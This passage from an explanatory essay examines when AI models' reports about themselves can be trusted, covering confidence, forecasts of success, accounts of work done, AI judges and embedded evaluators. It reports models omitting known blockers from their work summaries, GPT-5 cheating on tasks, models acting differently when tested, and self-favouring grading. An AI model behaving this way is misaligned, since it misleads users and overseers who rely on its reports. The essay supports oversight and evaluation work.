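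Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found much the same with agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Forecasts made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, although the difference was not always significant.

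This is odd, because a reviewer has seen the work and a forecaster has not. A model reviewing its own work may mostly repeat the reasoning that produced it, like the student who rereads their own grammatical mistake and sees nothing wrong. In the same study, calibration was best when the researchers asked the agent to look for bugs, which at least gave it a chance to find them, instead of asking whether the work was correct.

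Models were still overestimating their own success in late 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares three models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, the strongest, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The smaller Tmax-9B overestimated its rate by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

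A user who knows that GLM-5.2 usually overestimates its success by about 14 points can correct for this by treating a forecast of 70% as roughly 56%. But the correction may be badly wrong for a different kind of task.

### Accounts of work done

A model's report on its finished work consists of claims about events, such as which files it changed and whether its tests passed. The report can mislead even if every claim is true. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of the year's sales, and the file for March is missing. If the model summarises the other eleven months without mentioning March, the manager will probably think the summary covers the whole year.

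OpenAI found this fault in two models it released in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers and users want. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

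The similar scores on the other tests did not reassure the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra already seemed "pretty misaligned", so a new model that only matches it has not met a high standard.

The problem seems to be less what the models can detect than what they report by default. A missing file normally produces an error message, and OpenAI describes the obstacles as known, whereas Kruger and Dunning's low scorers could not see their own mistakes. Those students needed training before they could judge their answers, but the models only had to be told to mention more of what had gone wrong.

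The instructions make a report that mentions no obstacle better evidence that there was none. Suppose obstacles block 20 tasks out of 100 and the model mentions 8 of them. Of the 92 reports that mention no obstacle, 12 are about blocked tasks, or 13%. If instructions get the model to mention 16 of the 20, only 4 of the remaining 84 reports are misleading, or about 5%. The user can learn more by reading the log of the commands the model ran and the error messages it received. The computer writes this log automatically, so what the model leaves out of its report isn't thereby left out of the log.

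### Why a claim to be reliable is weak evidence

A model's general statement that it is reliable resembles Reid's example of the man who vouches for his own honesty. Suppose a company trains two models, one accurate and one not, on the same sample conversations, in which an assistant says that its answers are dependable. Both models will learn to produce that statement with equal likelihood, so it gives a user no reason to think they are using the accurate one. Training can also make the problem worse. If the company rewards answers that people like, and people like confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

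*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model, extends this criticism to all stated confidence. It claims that language models learn from text how people talk when they are sure of something, but not how often those people are right.

If models only imitated the way people express confidence, it would be hard to explain why most of those tested by Barkan and colleagues gave higher forecasts to tasks they could solve. Unlike Reid's man, who always says yes, a model gives forecasts that vary from task to task, so anyone who has the results can check whether the forecasts are higher for the tasks it solves.

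A company can also train a model so that its stated confidence depends partly on how often its answers were right during training. The company could ask the model questions with known answers and reward a low Brier score. A model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question scores 0.21 if it gives its confidence as 70% and 0.30 if it gives it as 100%, so the reward favours the accurate figure.

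But a user still has to judge whether their question resembles the training questions, because the same paper cites evidence that a model's self-assessment can be informative on familiar kinds of question and worse on unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, Aisha's record at sea level was a poor guide to her calculations at high altitude.

### Comparing reports with what happens inside

Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations in a way that nobody can examine a person's thoughts. As a model works on an answer, its state at each step is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers look for a direction in which this point moves when some feature changes, such as whether the answer is correct.

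*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a direction for accuracy. A model's position along it gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right. The model's stated confidence depends on a different direction, almost perpendicular to the first (their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). So the model contains a good estimate of its own accuracy, but its stated confidence hardly depends on that estimate.

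The researchers then read the internal estimate and adjusted the model's state so that its stated confidence would match. This reduced calibration error in every model they tested. The method builds an outside check into the model, because someone must collect many answers and know which were right before they can find the accuracy direction. If those answers were all about history, the direction might be a poor guide to the model's accuracy in chemistry.

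Both this paper and the work on small models, however, cite a 2026 finding that a model computes its confidence automatically while producing the answer, stores it, and retrieves it later. The confidence it reports is therefore not simply made up when someone asks for it, though it may still be a poor measure of accuracy.

Other experiments test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. In 2024 Felix Binder and co-authors trained a model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it was using more than the record. The method worked on simple tasks, such as predicting a feature of a short reply, but not on more complex ones.

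An experiment by Jan Betley and co-authors, published in 2025, bears more directly on competence. They trained a model on code with security flaws, without describing the code as flawed. When they asked the model about the code it wrote, it described the code as insecure. Training had changed the model's report of its competence along with the competence itself, which would not have happened if the model always described itself as reliable.

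In the same year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether the model detected an unusual thought. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. This shows that some reports depend on internal states, but missing four cases out of five is too many for the reports to be relied on. Detecting an inserted concept is also very different from detecting a mistake in one's own reasoning.

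### AI systems that grade AI systems

Models now produce far more work than people can check, so developers often have one model grade another. The simplest arrangement is for a model to grade itself, but there is good evidence that this biases the scores. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and co-authors asked models to rate summaries of news articles. The models rated their own summaries above those by other models and by people, even when human readers thought the summaries equally good. When further training made a model better at recognising its own writing, its preference for that writing grew in proportion.

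Using a different model as the judge removes only part of the bias. Shashwat Goel and co-authors found in 2025 that model judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In the same year, Elliot Kim and co-authors compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from different companies shared errors too, perhaps because the companies train them on much the same text.

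Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agree on has about a 2% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They then agree on the right answer 70% of the time and on a wrong one 6% of the time, so an answer they agree on has about an 8% chance of being wrong.

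A third and fourth model may share the same errors, so a different kind of check usually helps more. For example, running a program shows whether it crashes, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step even if other models accept it.

A model judge is also useful when it points to something that people can verify. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used an AI system to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating on its tasks. A person can confirm such a case by reading the passage, without trusting the reviewer. But a review that finds no cheating is much weaker evidence, since the reviewer may have missed something.

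AI judges do worst where no such check exists. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a METR test in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer who used these models to score another model's philosophy could not tell from the scores alone whether the philosophy or the scoring was at fault.

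### Why outside measurement is getting harder

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. This measure doesn't depend on what models say about themselves. It does require hard enough tasks, people who have done them, and a way to score the results, and all three are becoming harder to get.

If a model nearly always passes a test, the test can't measure how much more the model could do. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* notes that most of the tasks in the original measure took people eight hours or less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November the time horizon of public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

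Harder tests cost much more because people have to attempt them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting task design. If the time horizon of models, meaning the length of task they complete half the time, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 54 in that time.

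Scoring can be a problem even when there is enough money for testing. METR's update included tasks that require judgement, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This result is clear, but it rests on the opinion of a few experts instead of an automatic check. Clear results will be harder to get as models improve, because experts may disagree about a design that is nearly good enough, or fail to recognise one that is better than their own.

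Passing a test also leaves some doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even if the tests are typical of ordinary use, a model that fails one task in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

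### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its finished form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because companies use models internally long before releasing them, and that it shows too little, because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems covertly pursue unintended goals, wants outside assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

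Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October 2026. Six METR staff received access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements that followed in November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

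The OpenAI projects are small. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. A good score on those tests means little if they miss most deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them employee-level access, which these agreements do not provide.

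Even a well-placed assessor is only partly independent. METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results came partly from OpenAI's answers to questions about whether those results might be misleading. METR had good reason to ask, since OpenAI knew things that no outside test could reveal. But if OpenAI had misunderstood its own model, its answers and the test results could have misled METR in the same way. The caretaker who may be reading a copy of the lift display is a weaker check for the same reason.

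People outside the company then have to rely on the assessor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to list what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

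Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a more exact procedure, in which the developer would state specific claims about safety and the assessors would try to verify or falsify them. This has an advantage over a general inspection because the assessors know which result would count against a specific claim. An assessor who could only ever report finding no problem would be running something close to a no-lose test.

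### Which reports to rely on

A user's best guide is a record of how similar reports have turned out. The kind of record they need depends on the report:

| Report | Where it can help | Outside check it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer | Deciding which short factual answers to look up first | This model's past answers to similar questions, marked by someone who knew the right ones |
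| Forecast of success | Choosing which of many similar tasks to give the model, after correcting for overconfidence | Results of its earlier attempts, such as whether its programs ran correctly |
| Account of work done | Finding the changes and problems that the model mentions | The log of its actions and the files it changed |
| Another model's marks | Finding faults that a person can then confirm | A sample of work marked by people or by an automatic test |
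| General claim to be reliable | Almost nowhere | None, unless someone has tested the claim |

These records are easy to collect for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work. They are harder to collect for legal opinions, because another lawyer has to read each one. They are slow to collect for advice about which line of research to pursue, because the advice may take years to prove right or wrong. A model may give good research advice, but for now its confidence in that advice adds little reason to follow it.
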